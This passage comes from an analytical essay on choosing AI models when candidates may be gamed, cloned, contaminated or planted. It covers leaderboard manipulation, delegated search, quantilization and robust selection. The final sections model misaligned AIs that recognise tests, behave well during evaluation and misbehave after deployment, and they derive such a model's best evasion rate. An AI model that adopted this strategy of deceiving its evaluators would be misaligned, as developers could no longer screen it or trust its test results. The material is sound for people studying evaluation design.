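It is harder to establish whether smaller providers knew they could test privately. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and inferred that only some providers knew about the option, but the laboratories may have had no variants to test. The operators could publish the private scores to settle how large Meta's gain was.

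Other disagreements are about interpretation. Both sides accept that the two identical copies were equally good. LMArena considers the 17-point gap between their scores harmless because the margins of error overlap, but the researchers object that a provider could publish the higher score and move up four places. A buyer who looks at the margins will not take such a gap too seriously. However, the usual margin of error is misleading for the best of many scores, because it is centred on a number that is too high.

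The two sides also disagree about whether helping a provider find its best variant is a service or an unfair advantage, and whether identical rules for everyone are fair if they mostly benefit companies with many models. Neither side is neutral, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena was defending its own product.

### When submitting clones pays

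A supplier can gain by submitting duplicates of a model, even if every submission is public. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies providers that want to top a leaderboard, either the overall one or a narrower one such as the ranking of open-weight models. A provider may submit copies of one model, called clones, and the arena cannot tell that they are identical.

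Submitting a clone gives the provider another chance at a lucky score, which always helps. It also adds a competitor for every other model, which may help or hurt the original. Hays and colleagues prove that with enough models and enough votes per pair, the benefit of the extra chance outweighs any harm from the added competitor if the model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first. Cloning doesn't help if the model has no chance of coming first, and it is unnecessary if the provider is already sure to win.

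A provider can gain a large advantage by submitting copies of its model. If ten providers each submit one equally good model, each has a 10 per cent chance of coming first. If one of them submits ten copies instead, its chance rises to 10/19, or about 53 per cent.

Hays and colleagues simulated new votes to see how much cloning would matter in practice, treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality. Some models rose seven or more places with a single clone. The gains were largest on leaderboards with fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, such as those for coding and expert questions, and where many models had similar scores. The very best and very worst models gained little.

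Clones also make everyone's scores less precise. With 300 models there are 44,850 pairs to compare. If every provider submits each model twice, there are 179,700 pairs, so each pair gets about a quarter as many votes from the same total.

### Asking suppliers to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each provider ranks its own models when it submits them. The arena calculates scores as usual, then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its provider ranked above it.

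Suppose a provider submits two clones that happen to score 1,069 and 1,052. If it ranked the higher-scoring clone first, both clones keep their scores. If it ranked the other first, both get 1,052. The provider cannot know in advance which clone will score higher, so its best score is equally likely to be 1,069 or 1,052. On average, that is no better than submitting the model once.

This makes the method approximately clone-robust. For any small tolerance, given enough models and enough votes per pair, a provider can't raise its expected benefit by more than that tolerance over submitting each distinct model once, no matter how many copies it adds. The guarantee holds however the providers rank their models. It is only approximate because a clone is still a new competitor and can shift the other scores slightly. In the simulations, cloning gained almost nothing on average, though a few models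 rose by up to about two places.

The rankings can also make the leaderboard more accurate, because providers know something about their own models. If every provider ranks its models correctly, the correction never increases the largest error in any model's score. Hays and colleagues also tested the method with imperfect rankings, adding random errors and counting the pairs of models that ended up in the wrong order. The method still beat the ordinary leaderboard at most levels of error. It lost its advantage only when the number of wrongly ordered pairs was about as large as the number of models, around 300.

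Providers may also misrank their models on purpose. Suppose a provider has a strong closed model that will not win the overall leaderboard and a slightly weaker open-weight model that could win its own category. If the provider ranks them honestly, an unlucky score for the closed model also lowers the open-weight model's score, so the provider has a reason to rank the open-weight model first. Applying the correction separately within each leaderboard removes this incentive, though the same two models may then appear in a different order on different leaderboards. Another version of the correction ignores a provider's ranking of two models once their margins of error no longer overlap.

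A provider can still beat the method if it is allowed to add models later. It submits one clone, waits for the score, then submits another and ranks it above the first, repeating this until a clone scores well by chance. A buyer running a single competition can avoid the problem by having each provider name its main entry before testing starts and considering only that entry.

### When the supplier does the whole search

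A selector may be involved only at the end of testing. For example, a company hires a consultant to examine ten models and recommend one, but the consultant earns a larger commission on some models than on others. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) analyses how much the selector loses in such cases.

In their model, the supplier examines n candidates drawn independently from the same distribution. Each candidate has one value to the selector and another to the supplier. The selector announces which proposals it will accept, and the supplier proposes the acceptable candidate it likes best. The selector can verify the proposed candidate's value but never sees the others. It would not help the selector to demand a report on all n candidates, because the supplier would send whichever report led to the outcome it preferred.

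Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that a selector that accepts any candidate above a suitable threshold gets, on average, at least half of what it would get by examining the same n candidates itself. One such threshold is the value that the best of the n candidates has an even chance of exceeding. The selector has to know how many candidates the supplier will examine, but not what the supplier wants.

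The proof relies on the prophet inequality, which guarantees a selector without recall half the expected value of the best candidate. The supplier proposes its favourite among the candidates that meet the threshold. A selector without recall would accept the same candidate if the candidates arrived in the supplier's order of preference, favourite first. The guarantee holds for any order of arrival, so it holds whatever the supplier prefers.

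The table shows the selector's average payoff when there are ten candidates, whose values to the selector are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 100. The selector gets nothing if no candidate meets the threshold. If it searched alone and took the best candidate, it would average 90.9.

| Threshold | Supplier's preferences unrelated to the selector's | Supplier prefers the selector's worst acceptable candidate |
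|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 9.1 |
| 45.5 | 72.7 | 54.5 |
| 77 | 82.0 | 78.3 |
| 93.3 | 48.3 | 48.2 |

With a threshold of 77, the selector gets 86 per cent of what it would get alone, even from a supplier whose interests are directly opposed to its own. A threshold of 93.3, which has an even chance of being met, does much worse. It is designed to protect against unfavourable distributions, and a selector who knows the distribution can do better.

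The best threshold also depends on how many candidates the supplier examines. If the selector announces a threshold of 77, expecting the supplier with unrelated preferences to examine ten candidates, but the supplier examines only two, the average payoff is 36. The best threshold for two candidates is 33, which gives an average payoff of 59.

In some cases no acceptance threshold gets the selector much more than half of what it would average by searching alone. Suppose each of ten candidates has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth 1, and the consultant earns more commission on the ordinary ones. Searching alone, the selector would average almost 2, because there is about a 1 per cent chance that at least one of the ten is worth 100. If the selector accepts ordinary models, the consultant nearly always proposes one, so the selector averages about 1. If it accepts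 only models worth 100, it gets one about 1 per cent of the time and otherwise gets nothing, so it again averages about 1.

The guarantee improves if the two sides' preferences are unrelated. For continuous values, the selector can then use a threshold to secure at least 63 per cent of what it would get alone. If the selector can see how much the supplier gains from the proposal, it can demand a higher value from models that benefit the supplier more. This raises the guarantee to nearly 74.5 per cent when there are many candidates.

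### Costly tests and competing suppliers

When testing is expensive, the threshold should account for the cost. Kleinberg and Kleinberg also study options whose values everyone knows but which may not work. The supplier pays c to find out whether an option works, which it does with probability p, and the selector counts this cost as a loss. An option worth x to the selector has a reservation value of x − c/p, as in Weitzman's search rule. The selector can secure half of the best achievable net payoff by accepting only working options whose reservation value is above a threshold.

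For example, a custom model would be worth 100 if it works, but it has only a 10 per cent chance of working and costs 8 to test, which gives it a reservation value of 20. A standard model would be worth 60 if it works, has an 80 per cent chance of working and costs 4 to test, which gives it a reservation value of 55. If the selector demands a value of at least 70, the supplier will test the custom model, for an average net payoff of 2. If the selector instead demands a reservation value of at least 50, the supplier will test the standard model, for an average net payoff of 44, provided the supplier gains enough from it to cover the cost of the test.

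Bechtel and Dughmi (2020), in *Delegated Stochastic Probing*, replace the costs with limits on which candidates the supplier may test, such as any five out of 20. The selector chooses a set of five in advance and announces that it will accept only a candidate from that set that meets a threshold. Fixing the set loses at most about 37 per cent of the value that a selector could get by choosing each test in light of earlier results, and the threshold secures half of what remains, so the overall guarantee is about 32 per cent. Bechtel and Dughmi also find that accepting some proposals only with a certain probability can help the selector in some cases, but does not improve on the guarantee of half when the supplier can test everything.

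Using several suppliers can recover much of what the selector loses by delegating. Suppose the ten candidates in the table are split among five suppliers with unrelated preferences, two each, and the selector takes the best of their five proposals. Even if each supplier ignores the competition and proposes its own favourite, the selector averages 83.3 without any threshold, slightly more than with a single supplier and the best threshold. If the suppliers care only about winning, each proposes the candidate most valuable to the selector, who then gets the full 90.9. If the suppliers collude, they act as one supplier and the benefit is lost.

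### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What the selector needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Registering every run | Control of the test, so that nobody can run it unrecorded | Suppliers practise on similar tests |
| Limiting submissions | Knowledge of who is behind each submission | A smaller bias remains |
| Suppliers ranking their own models | Rankings fixed before any results | Suppliers add clones later |
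| Fresh tests | New items and the money to run them | Suppliers have trained on similar items |
| Announced threshold | A reliable measure of value, and commitment | The supplier proposes a barely acceptable model |

Registration gives the selector the number it needs to correct the scores, but it works only if the selector or an independent body runs the tests. A vendor can run a public benchmark on its own computers as often as it likes without anyone else knowing. Limits are easier to apply on a site like Arena, which receives every submission, though a company could evade them by submitting under other names. If the variants are equally good, a limit of three reduces the bias to about 0.85 standard errors, compared with 2.0 for 27 variants.

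A fresh test requires no information from the supplier. If the buyer in the first example retests the variant that vendor B chose, B loses the benefit of its lucky error and beats vendor A only 36 per cent of the time, however many variants it tried. B keeps any real improvement it found. The test items have to be new, however. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 per cent of the prompts they received from Arena in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

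The buyer should also retest only one entry per vendor, or a vendor with many clones will have several chances in the final round as well.

An announced threshold works best with a test the supplier has not already run. The theory of delegated search assumes that the selector can measure the proposed model's value exactly. A supplier that can run the selector's test in advance can search for a model that passes by luck, and a higher threshold makes the supplier search longer.

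The selector also has to commit to its threshold, as it does when vendors choose their own evidence. With ten candidates and a threshold of 77, no candidate qualifies about 7 per cent of the time. A supplier that expects the selector to settle for less in those cases can propose a model worth 70 even when it has found a better one.

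## Planted candidates and worst-case guarantees

A vendor that submits twenty variants of a model wants one of them to win. Someone who plants a candidate may also want it to win, or may only want the selector to choose badly. The planted candidate can do harm by being deployed or by setting a standard that no honest candidate can meet.

### How one score can block every later candidate

Bradac, Gupta and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robust Algorithms for the Secretary Problem* that one very high value at the start makes the secretary rule fail. With ten candidates, the selector declines the first three, then accepts the first one that scores higher than all of them. If one of the first three is a planted model with an unbeatable score, the selector declines the other seven too, and the chance of choosing the best honest candidate falls from 40 per cent to zero.

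A contaminated benchmark score, from a model trained on the test questions, has the same effect. Suppose honest models score between 70 and 85, and an early contaminated model scores 98. The buyer then waits for a model that beats 98, and none does. The vendor whose model the buyer already uses has the most to gain, because a buyer who rejects every candidate keeps the current model. A vendor that wants to win the contract can instead enter its contaminated model fourth, where the buyer accepts it at once.

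One simple defence is to compare later candidates with the second-highest early score, so that one planted candidate can't set the threshold, though two still can. Suppose the selector declines the first four of ten candidates and then accepts the first that beats the second-highest of the four. If one of the four is planted and unbeatable, the selector gets the best of the nine honest candidates 40.6 per cent of the time. If no candidate is planted, the selector gets the best of the ten 26.7 per cent of the time, compared with 39.9 per cent under the ordinary rule. The defence is worth using if the chance of one such plant is above about one in four.

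A threshold that the selector fixes in advance doesn't depend on early scores, so nobody can raise it, but it can still fail. *Robust Secretary and Prophet Algorithms for Packing Integer Programs* (Argue, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding about a popular threshold, the value that the best candidate has an even chance of exceeding. This threshold normally secures half of the expected maximum, but the result can become arbitrarily bad if somebody makes an early candidate slightly better.

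For example, suppose the first of two candidates is worthless, and the second is worth 1,000 with probability 40 per cent and otherwise something between 0 and 1. The threshold is then about 0.83, and the selector averages 400. If the first vendor improves its model to 0.84, the selector accepts it and never sees the second. A threshold of half the expected maximum, about 200, avoids this. The earlier proof for that threshold still works when vendors improve their models, provided the improvements are real and don't depend on the values of later candidates. The proof fails when only the score improves, because the selector then receives less than the threshold.

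### Guarantees when some arrivals are hostile

Bradac and colleagues study how much a selector can guarantee when some candidates are planted. They call their model the Byzantine secretary problem, after a term in distributed computing for components that may behave arbitrarily. An adversary first chooses every candidate's value and the arrival times of the planted candidates. The honest candidates then arrive at random times. The selector knows roughly how many candidates there are, but not how many are planted or which ones.

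No rule can reliably find the best honest candidate in this setting. Suppose nine planted candidates arrive in order of increasing value, and the best honest candidate is better than all of them. When it arrives, it looks like another new best. It is equally likely to be any of the ten, so the selector has at most a 10 per cent chance of choosing it. With R planted candidates, the limit is 1/(R + 1).

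Bradac and colleagues therefore count the selection as a success if the chosen candidate is at least as good as the second-best honest one. This standard is reasonable if at least two honest candidates are good, and the value of one good candidate then helps the selector recognise the other.

Their methods exploit a dilemma for the adversary. Suppose the selector watches the first half of the period and then accepts the first candidate that beats everything seen so far. This succeeds if the second-best honest candidate arrives in the first half, the best arrives in the second half, and no planted candidate in the first half is as good as the second-best honest one. There is a 25 per cent chance that the two honest candidates arrive in those halves. To stop this, the adversary has to plant a high value in the first half, and in any other interval the selector might watch. But the planted values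 can't be enormous, because the selector sometimes picks a candidate at random and would do very well if it picked one of those. The planted values are therefore fairly close to the second-best honest value, and the selector can use them to estimate it.

Argue and colleagues turn this into an explicit search for the right bar:

1. Record every value seen in the first quarter of the period. These are the possible bars.
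2. Divide the next half of the period into short intervals. In each one, set the bar at the median of the bars that are still possible.
3. If a candidate clears the bar, accept it and rule out the lower bars. If none does, rule out the higher ones.

Each interval halves the list, so the search soon ends. If the second-best honest candidate arrived in the first quarter, at least one candidate accepted by the end of the search is good enough. A second procedure handles cases where the adversary hasn't planted a high value in most intervals. The selector can deploy only one candidate, so it decides at random beforehand which acceptance to act on, which is why the guarantee is small.

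| Aim | Bradac and colleagues | Argue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a candidate at least as good as the second-best honest one | Proportional to 1/(log n)², with no explicit method | Proportional to 1/log n |
| Expected value, as a share of the second-best honest value | Proportional to 1/(log* n)² | Proportional to 1/log* n |
| Value when choosing many candidates | Within a small share ε of the best honest set that leaves out the top candidate | Within α + ε of the best honest set, where α is the planted share |

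n is the number of candidates, and log* n is the number of times the logarithm must be applied to bring n down to 1 or less. With base 2, log* n is 3 for ten candidates and 5 for a million. The guarantees for a single choice hold even if all but two candidates are planted.

For a buyer with ten vendors, however, these guarantees are weaker than the odds of choosing at random. Going by the constants in the proof, the method of Argue and colleagues succeeds at least 0.15 per cent of the time with ten candidates. Picking one of the ten at random gets one of the two best honest candidates 20 per cent of the time. The guarantee beats random choice only once there are about 3,500 candidates, though the method may do better in practice than the proof shows.

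The guarantees are much stronger when the selector can choose many candidates. The selector divides candidates into value levels and at first reserves every place for the highest level. Places left empty during one interval pass to the next level down. A planted candidate with a huge value then takes up one place and can't block the rest. But the proof by Bradac and colleagues, which they did not try to optimise, requires room for billions of choices to get within 10 per cent. The stronger result of Argue and colleagues also requires a rough estimate of the best achievable total, and that total must not depend on a few candidates.

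Both papers assume that a planted candidate is worth its score, which is the more serious limitation for AI models. In both, the adversary can only disturb the order, and a selector who picks a high-value planted candidate has succeeded. But an AI model with contaminated scores or a hidden harmful behaviour is worth less than its score, perhaps far less.

### Choosing at random among the leaders

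With recall, a selector can test every candidate and choose the one with the highest score, so no candidate can block a good one by going first. But this makes it easy to get a planted model deployed. Suppose each of 100 candidates has a 1 per cent chance of being planted, and planted candidates outscore all honest ones. The probability that at least one is planted is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and in that case the selector deploys a planted model.

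If the selector instead picks at random from the ten highest scorers, the chance of picking a planted candidate falls to 10 per cent. On average, one of the 100 candidates is planted, and each of the top ten has a one-in-ten chance of being picked.

Jessica Taylor proposed the general version in 2016 and called it quantilization. The selector starts from a base distribution P, here an equal chance for every candidate, and draws from the top share q by score. No candidate's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q. If h(x) is the harm from deploying candidate x, and Q(x) is its new probability, then

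Σ Q(x)h(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(x)h(x)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the harm from picking at random. If a share p of the candidates is planted, the chance of deploying a planted one is at most p/q. The bound holds even if the selector doesn't know what the harm is or which candidates could cause it.

*When to use quantilization* recalls that this rule gives the best guarantee in Taylor's setting. An adversary who can place the harm anywhere will place it on the candidate whose probability the selector has raised the most. The selector should therefore limit the largest increase. Within that limit, it gets the highest average score by raising the probability of every candidate in the top share equally.

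Benchmark scores often tie, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a definition that allows for this. If six of the 100 candidates score above 90 and eight score exactly 90, those six each keep a 10 per cent chance of being chosen, and the eight share the remaining 40 per cent.

This lowers the expected score. If honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best of 100 averages 99.0 and the top ten average 94.6. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, the loss is about 3.9 points. The loss in actual quality is smaller, because the top score is partly luck.

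The best number of candidates to draw from depends on the harm, which is the difference between a planted candidate's score and its true value. A harm of 100 means that a planted model with a perfect score is worth nothing. In the table, scores are spread evenly and each candidate has a 1 per cent chance of being planted.

| Harm | Best number to draw from | Average value | Average value of the top scorer |
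|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 85 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 55 | −535 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0 | −3,071 |

With a harm of 5,000, even a random pick has an average value of zero. If the harm is larger, the selector should deploy none of the candidates. Quantilization is therefore useful only when a random candidate would be tolerable. *When to use quantilization* expresses doubt that this condition holds for fully general, autonomous tasks, where actions can have astronomical effects, but leaves the question open for narrower tasks.

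*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a version with a fixed pass mark. An AI agent that may receive false rewards in some situations picks at random among the situations where the reward appears to meet the mark. Its average loss is close to zero when few situations are corrupt. A pass mark is simpler to apply than a share, but it gives little protection if hardly any honest candidates reach it.

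A selector who knows the number of planted candidates can calculate a guarantee directly. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Byzantine Game Theory*, consider four boxes labelled 8, 7, 5 and 4, one of which is empty. Taking the 8 guarantees nothing. Tossing a coin between the 8 and the 7 guarantees an average of 3.5. The best plan is to choose among the top three with probabilities of about 27, 31 and 43 per cent, which guarantees 4.27. Each probability is proportional to 1 divided by the label, so the average loss is the same whichever of the three is empty. With t empty boxes, drawing from the top i in this way guarantees

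(i − t) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/vᵢ)

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the labels in descending order. The selector tries every i above t and uses the best. Adding the fourth box would lower the guarantee to 4.18.

If ten models score from 81 to 90 and one of them is worthless, the best plan is to pick at random from all ten. The best choice of probabilities guarantees an expected score of 76.9, and equal probabilities guarantee 76.5, so the exact probabilities hardly matter when scores are close. The draw has to stay secret until submissions close, because an adversary who knows the outcome can make the chosen model the worthless one.

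Clones also defeat a random draw. If one supplier enters ten planted models and they take the top ten places, the selector is certain to deploy one of them. The bound still holds, because the planted share p is now 10 per cent and p/q is 1. Allowing each supplier only one entry keeps p low.

The selector may also be tempted to draw from fewer and fewer candidates. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that quantilization has a setting that can be adjusted in a way that seems to improve performance but raises the risk, until a possibly sudden failure. A selector who goes from the top ten to the top three sees better scores but can't tell from them that the risk from planted candidates has more than doubled.

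### Why a wider search can make the choice worse

Testing more candidates normally improves the best one found, so the only reason to stop is the cost of testing. When some candidates are planted, there is another reason to stop, because each additional test raises the chance of encountering one. Suppose one candidate in 20 is good, one in 1,000 is planted, and the rest fail the test. Suppose also that planted candidates score highest. The table shows the chance of deploying a good model.

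| Candidates tested | Deploying the top scorer | Picking at random among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 77 | 91% | 96% |
| 300 | 74% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 98% |

A selector who deploys the top scorer should stop at 77 candidates even if testing is free. A small search will probably include a good model and no planted one, but a large search will probably also include a planted model, which gets the top score and is deployed.

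Some writers on AI alignment have made the same argument about an AI that searches possible futures for the one that best meets its criteria. Futures that people would accept are rare, and deceptive futures, which look wonderful but are terrible, are rarer still. A limited search may find an acceptable future without finding a deceptive one, but an unlimited search is sure to find a deceptive one and rank it higher.

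Critics object that searching less does not change the proportion of good candidates among those that look good. This is true, and the right-hand column shows that a wider search therefore does no harm when the selector picks at random among passing candidates. The danger comes from searching widely and then picking the candidate with the highest score. Critics also point out that lowering the pass mark does not improve a candidate's qualities that the test doesn't measure. A selector who cares about those qualities has to test for them.

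Testing fewer candidates limits the risk of deploying a planted one about as well as picking at random from the top scorers. If the selector tests only ten of the 100 candidates and takes the best, the chance of deploying a planted one is 9.6 per cent, almost the same as with a random pick from the top ten of all 100. The average score is 90.9, compared with 94.6 for the random pick, but the selector runs 90 fewer evaluations. Testing all 100 therefore adds about 0.04 points per extra evaluation, and is worthwhile only if that gain outweighs the cost of an evaluation.

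A wide search can also go wrong when nobody has planted a candidate. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), the effect is weak if the gap between score and true value follows a normal distribution. If very large gaps are more common, as under a power law, the candidates with the highest scores can be worse than those just below them. Even when score and value have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than roughly the top half of candidates can be counterproductive.

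That extreme case probably doesn't describe most benchmarks, because a score capped at 100 can't overstate ordinary quality by much. But harm after deployment has no cap, so the gap between score and value can still be very large for a few models.

### Checking the finalists

Picking at random sacrifices quality every time to protect against a planted candidate that may not exist. Checking the top scorer with a method unrelated to the score may sacrifice less. The selector deploys that candidate if it passes and otherwise moves on to the runner-up.

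In the example with 100 candidates, this takes at most two checks on average. If the check catches 90 per cent of planted candidates and passes all honest ones, the chance of deploying a planted one is 9.5 per cent, about the same as with a random pick from the top ten. The selector also keeps nearly the full 99 points, so checking is better than the random pick if each check subtracts less than about 2 points. A selector who needs more protection can draw at random from the top ten and check each draw until one passes, which cuts the chance of deploying a planted candidate to about 1.2 per cent.

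A wide search remains dangerous even with a check. With 1,000 candidates and the same proportion planted, the chance that the top-scorer method deploys a planted one is back at 63 per cent, because with more planted candidates, at least one is more likely to pass the check. The figures also assume that the check is independent of the score. Another benchmark that the planted model has trained on would not help, and a model that behaves well whenever it is under test may pass any check of its behaviour.

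If the evidence consists of head-to-head comparisons, as on Arena, the selector needs a longer shortlist. *Robust Max Selection* (Dang and Huang, 2024) assumes that comparisons between honest candidates are always right, while those involving any of k corrupted candidates can have any result. It proves that a shortlist of 2k + 1 candidates is always enough to include the best honest one, and that some cases require that many. The selector then inspects the shortlist by hand.

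With one corrupted candidate, three models may beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, and the results don't show which is corrupt. A shortlist of 2k + 1 is enough because the best honest candidate can lose only to corrupted ones, so it has at most k losses. Only the k corrupted candidates and the best k + 1 honest ones can have so few losses, so the selector can shortlist the candidates with the fewest. For 100 models of which two are corrupted, five finalists are enough, and Dang and Huang's method finds a suitable five with 485 comparisons instead of all 4,950. Real votes are noisy, so a real shortlist would have to be longer.

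### When worst-case rules are too cautious

Guarding against an adversary can do a buyer more harm than the adversary would. Gupta and Singla show that if an opponent controls the whole sequence, a selector who cannot return to earlier candidates can do no better than pick a position at random. The opponent presents rapidly rising values that stop at an unpredictable point, after which every candidate is worthless. With ten candidates, the selector gets the best one 10 per cent of the time. A buyer who planned for such an opponent when dealing with ordinary vendors would give up the 40 per cent chance of success that the secretary rule offers when candidates arrive in random order.

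The same applies to picking at random among the top candidates. If the chance that a candidate is planted is one in 100,000 instead of one in 100, drawing from the top ten of 100 still gives up 4.5 points but lowers the chance of deploying a planted model only from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent. This is worthwhile only if the harm from deploying a planted model exceeds about 5,000 points. A developer choosing among its own checkpoints, with good control over who can alter them, should usually take the best one and spend the money on a check.

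Worst-case rules are easier to justify when somebody has both a motive and an opportunity to plant a candidate. Examples include a model of unknown origin from a public download site, and a competition in which entrants can submit anonymously, know the selection rule and choose when they are evaluated. A leading score that falls sharply on fresh questions is direct evidence of contamination, and the selector should then suspect the supplier's other entries.

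A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. *Embedded Agency* notes that adversaries have a reason to wait until testing is over before they start manipulating, and that some adversaries appear only once the optimisation is powerful enough. Years of honest entries in small contracts are therefore a poor guide to how an entrant will behave in a competition where much more is at stake.

Some precautions take so little effort that they are worth taking even without evidence of an adversary. Evaluating the candidates in random order stops anyone from choosing the position that does the most damage. If a model's score would set the bar for all the others, the buyer can retest that model on new questions. This takes one extra evaluation, and it removes the unbeatable score of 98 before the buyer rejects any honest model because of it.

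## Models that may recognise the test

The selector learns nothing from a test that misaligned models always recognise, because these models can behave well until they are deployed. A misaligned model that cannot tell a test from real use risks failing a test whenever it misbehaves, and gains nothing from deployment if it always behaves well.

### The choice facing a misaligned model

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, treat this as a game between a selector and a model:

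1. The selector chooses a number of tests and a rule for deciding, from the results, whether to deploy the model.
2. The model is either aligned or misaligned, and only the model knows which.
3. In each test, the model takes either the action the selector wants or a bad one.
4. The selector applies the rule.
5. If the selector deploys the model, it faces the same choice again on a real task.

The model knows these rules, but it cannot remember earlier tests, and the real task looks just like them. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. Since every occasion looks the same to the model, it has to misbehave with the same probability on each. A developer can easily remove the memory by running a fresh copy of the model each time, but making the tests look real is much harder.

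In a simple version, a misaligned model gains 1 if it misbehaves once deployed, and otherwise gets nothing. It misbehaves with probability d on each occasion, and the selector rejects it if it fails any of k tests. The model passes them all with probability (1 − d)ᵏ, so its expected gain is d(1 − d)ᵏ. The derivative of this is

(1 − d)ᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − (k + 1)d)

which is zero when d = 1/(k + 1). The table shows what happens when the model makes this choice.

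| Tests | Chance of misbehaving each time | Chance of passing every test | Chance of harmful deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 41% | 8.2% |
| 9 | 10% | 39% | 3.9% |
| 99 | 1% | 37% | 0.4% |

Chen and colleagues distinguish two benefits of testing. The selector catches some misaligned models before deployment (the screening effect), and the misaligned models it misses behave well most of the time because they cannot save their bad behaviour for the real task (the disciplining effect). In this simple version, almost all the benefit of tests beyond the first few comes from the disciplining effect.

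These figures cover a single real task. A deployed model may handle thousands, and for some kinds of harm one bad act is enough. If the model gains by misbehaving at least once in M real tasks, the same figures hold if k is the number of tests per real task. The selector would need 9,000 tests to keep the chance of harm at 3.9 per cent over 1,000 real tasks. With only nine tests, the chance would be about 95 per cent.

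### When good behaviour costs the model something

The game that Chen and colleagues analyse is harsher on the misaligned model, which loses 1 if it takes the good action after deployment and gains R if it takes the bad one. Deployment is then worthless to it if it behaves well more than R/(R + 1) of the time. Against a selector who rejects any failure, its best probability of behaving well is

k/(k + 1) × R/(R + 1)

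If R is 3 and there are four tests, the model behaves well on each test 60 per cent of the time, so it passes all four 13 per cent of the time. With nine tests, it passes them all only 3 per cent of the time. As tests are added, its chance of passing them all approaches zero instead of levelling off at 37 per cent, so the selector can screen out nearly all misaligned models.

A selector can sometimes do better by also deploying misaligned models, if it can induce them to behave well most of the time. Suppose R is 3, half of all models are misaligned, and the selector gains 1 from a good action and loses 1 from a bad one. Deploying only the aligned models yields 0.5 on average. The selector could instead run a very large number of tests and accept any model that behaves well in at least a set share of them, just under 75 per cent. Misaligned models would then behave well about 75 per cent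 of the time after deployment too. Each would yield 0.5 on average, raising the selector's overall average payoff to 0.75.

This works only if R × G is above 1, where G is the selector's gain from a good action divided by its loss from a bad one. If a bad action would be a disaster, G is tiny, so the selector should aim only to screen.

The lenient rule also works only if the selector can commit to it. A selector who believes that even misaligned models behave well 75 per cent of the time would want to deploy every model, whatever its test results. A misaligned model that expected this would always misbehave. Without commitment, the selector can still get the 0.5 from perfect screening. Two tests are enough in this example.

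The selector can also let the model remember its tests but keep it uncertain by hiding how many there will be. If the selector draws the number of tests at random from 0 to 9, a misaligned model does best to misbehave immediately, and the selector catches it nine times in ten. One time in ten, the selector has to deploy the model untested. Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of testing is useless if the selector cannot commit to the plan in advance. A misaligned model can behave well until the last possible test is over, so a selector who would not deploy the model untested would not deploy it after the tests either.

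### When the model sometimes recognises a test

Tests are rarely perfect copies of real use. Return to the simple version, and suppose the model recognises each test with probability p, and otherwise has no clue whether it is in a test or in real use. It behaves well whenever it recognises a test, so it fails any one test with probability (1 − p)d. Its expected gain is

d × (1 − (1 − p)d)ᵏ

This is largest when (1 − p)d = 1/(k + 1), so when the model sees no clue that it is being tested, it misbehaves with probability 1/((1 − p)(k + 1)), or always if this formula gives more than 1. If the formula gives 1 or less, the chance of harmful deployment is the earlier figure divided by 1 − p. With four tests, that chance rises from 8.2 per cent to 16 per cent if the model recognises half of all tests, and to 41 per cent if it recognises 80 per cent of them.

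In all three cases, a misaligned model passes the four tests 41 per cent of the time. A model that recognises more tests misbehaves more in those it doesn't recognise, and the two effects cancel out. A steady failure rate therefore doesn't show a developer that its tests still work.

The best number of tests depends on their cost. Suppose one model in ten is misaligned, a harmful deployment costs 1,000, and each test costs 1. The selector should minimise the number of tests plus 100 times the chance that a misaligned model is deployed and does harm. That chance is very close to 1/(e(k + ½)(1 − p)) when there are enough tests, so the best number is roughly

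√(100/(e(1 − p))) − ½

More generally, the 100 is the expected harm without any tests divided by the cost of one test.

| Tests recognised | Best number of tests | Chance that a misaligned model does harm | Tests plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5.7% | 11.7 |
| 50% | 8 | 8.7% | 16.7 |
| 80% | 13 | 14% | 26.6 |
| 95% | 27 | 27% | 53.8 |
| 99% | 0 | 100% | 100 |

As models get better at recognising tests, the best number of tests rises at first and then falls to zero. At 99 per cent recognition, the first test saves only as much as it costs. If an aligned model is worth 50, deploying a model that passes is worthwhile at 80 per cent recognition, where the average benefit of 45 exceeds the total cost of 26.6, but not at 95 per cent. The table also shows that making the tests realistic enough to lower recognition from 80 to 50 per cent is worth about 10, the cost of ten tests.

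A rejected model may be followed by another with the same aims. Chen and colleagues point out that this could make misaligned models less disciplined, but leave the analysis for later work. In the simple version with four tests and no recognition, suppose the developer tests candidates until one passes, half of all candidates are misaligned, and the misaligned ones share the same aims. Each misaligned candidate then misbehaves 25 per cent of the time instead of 20. If the first candidate is misaligned, the search ends in harm 12.0 per cent of the time, compared with 11.6 per cent if each model pursues only its own deployment. Both figures are higher than the 8.2 per cent for a single misaligned candidate, mostly because later misaligned candidates also get a chance to pass, and shared aims add little.

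### How a safety argument depends on its assumptions

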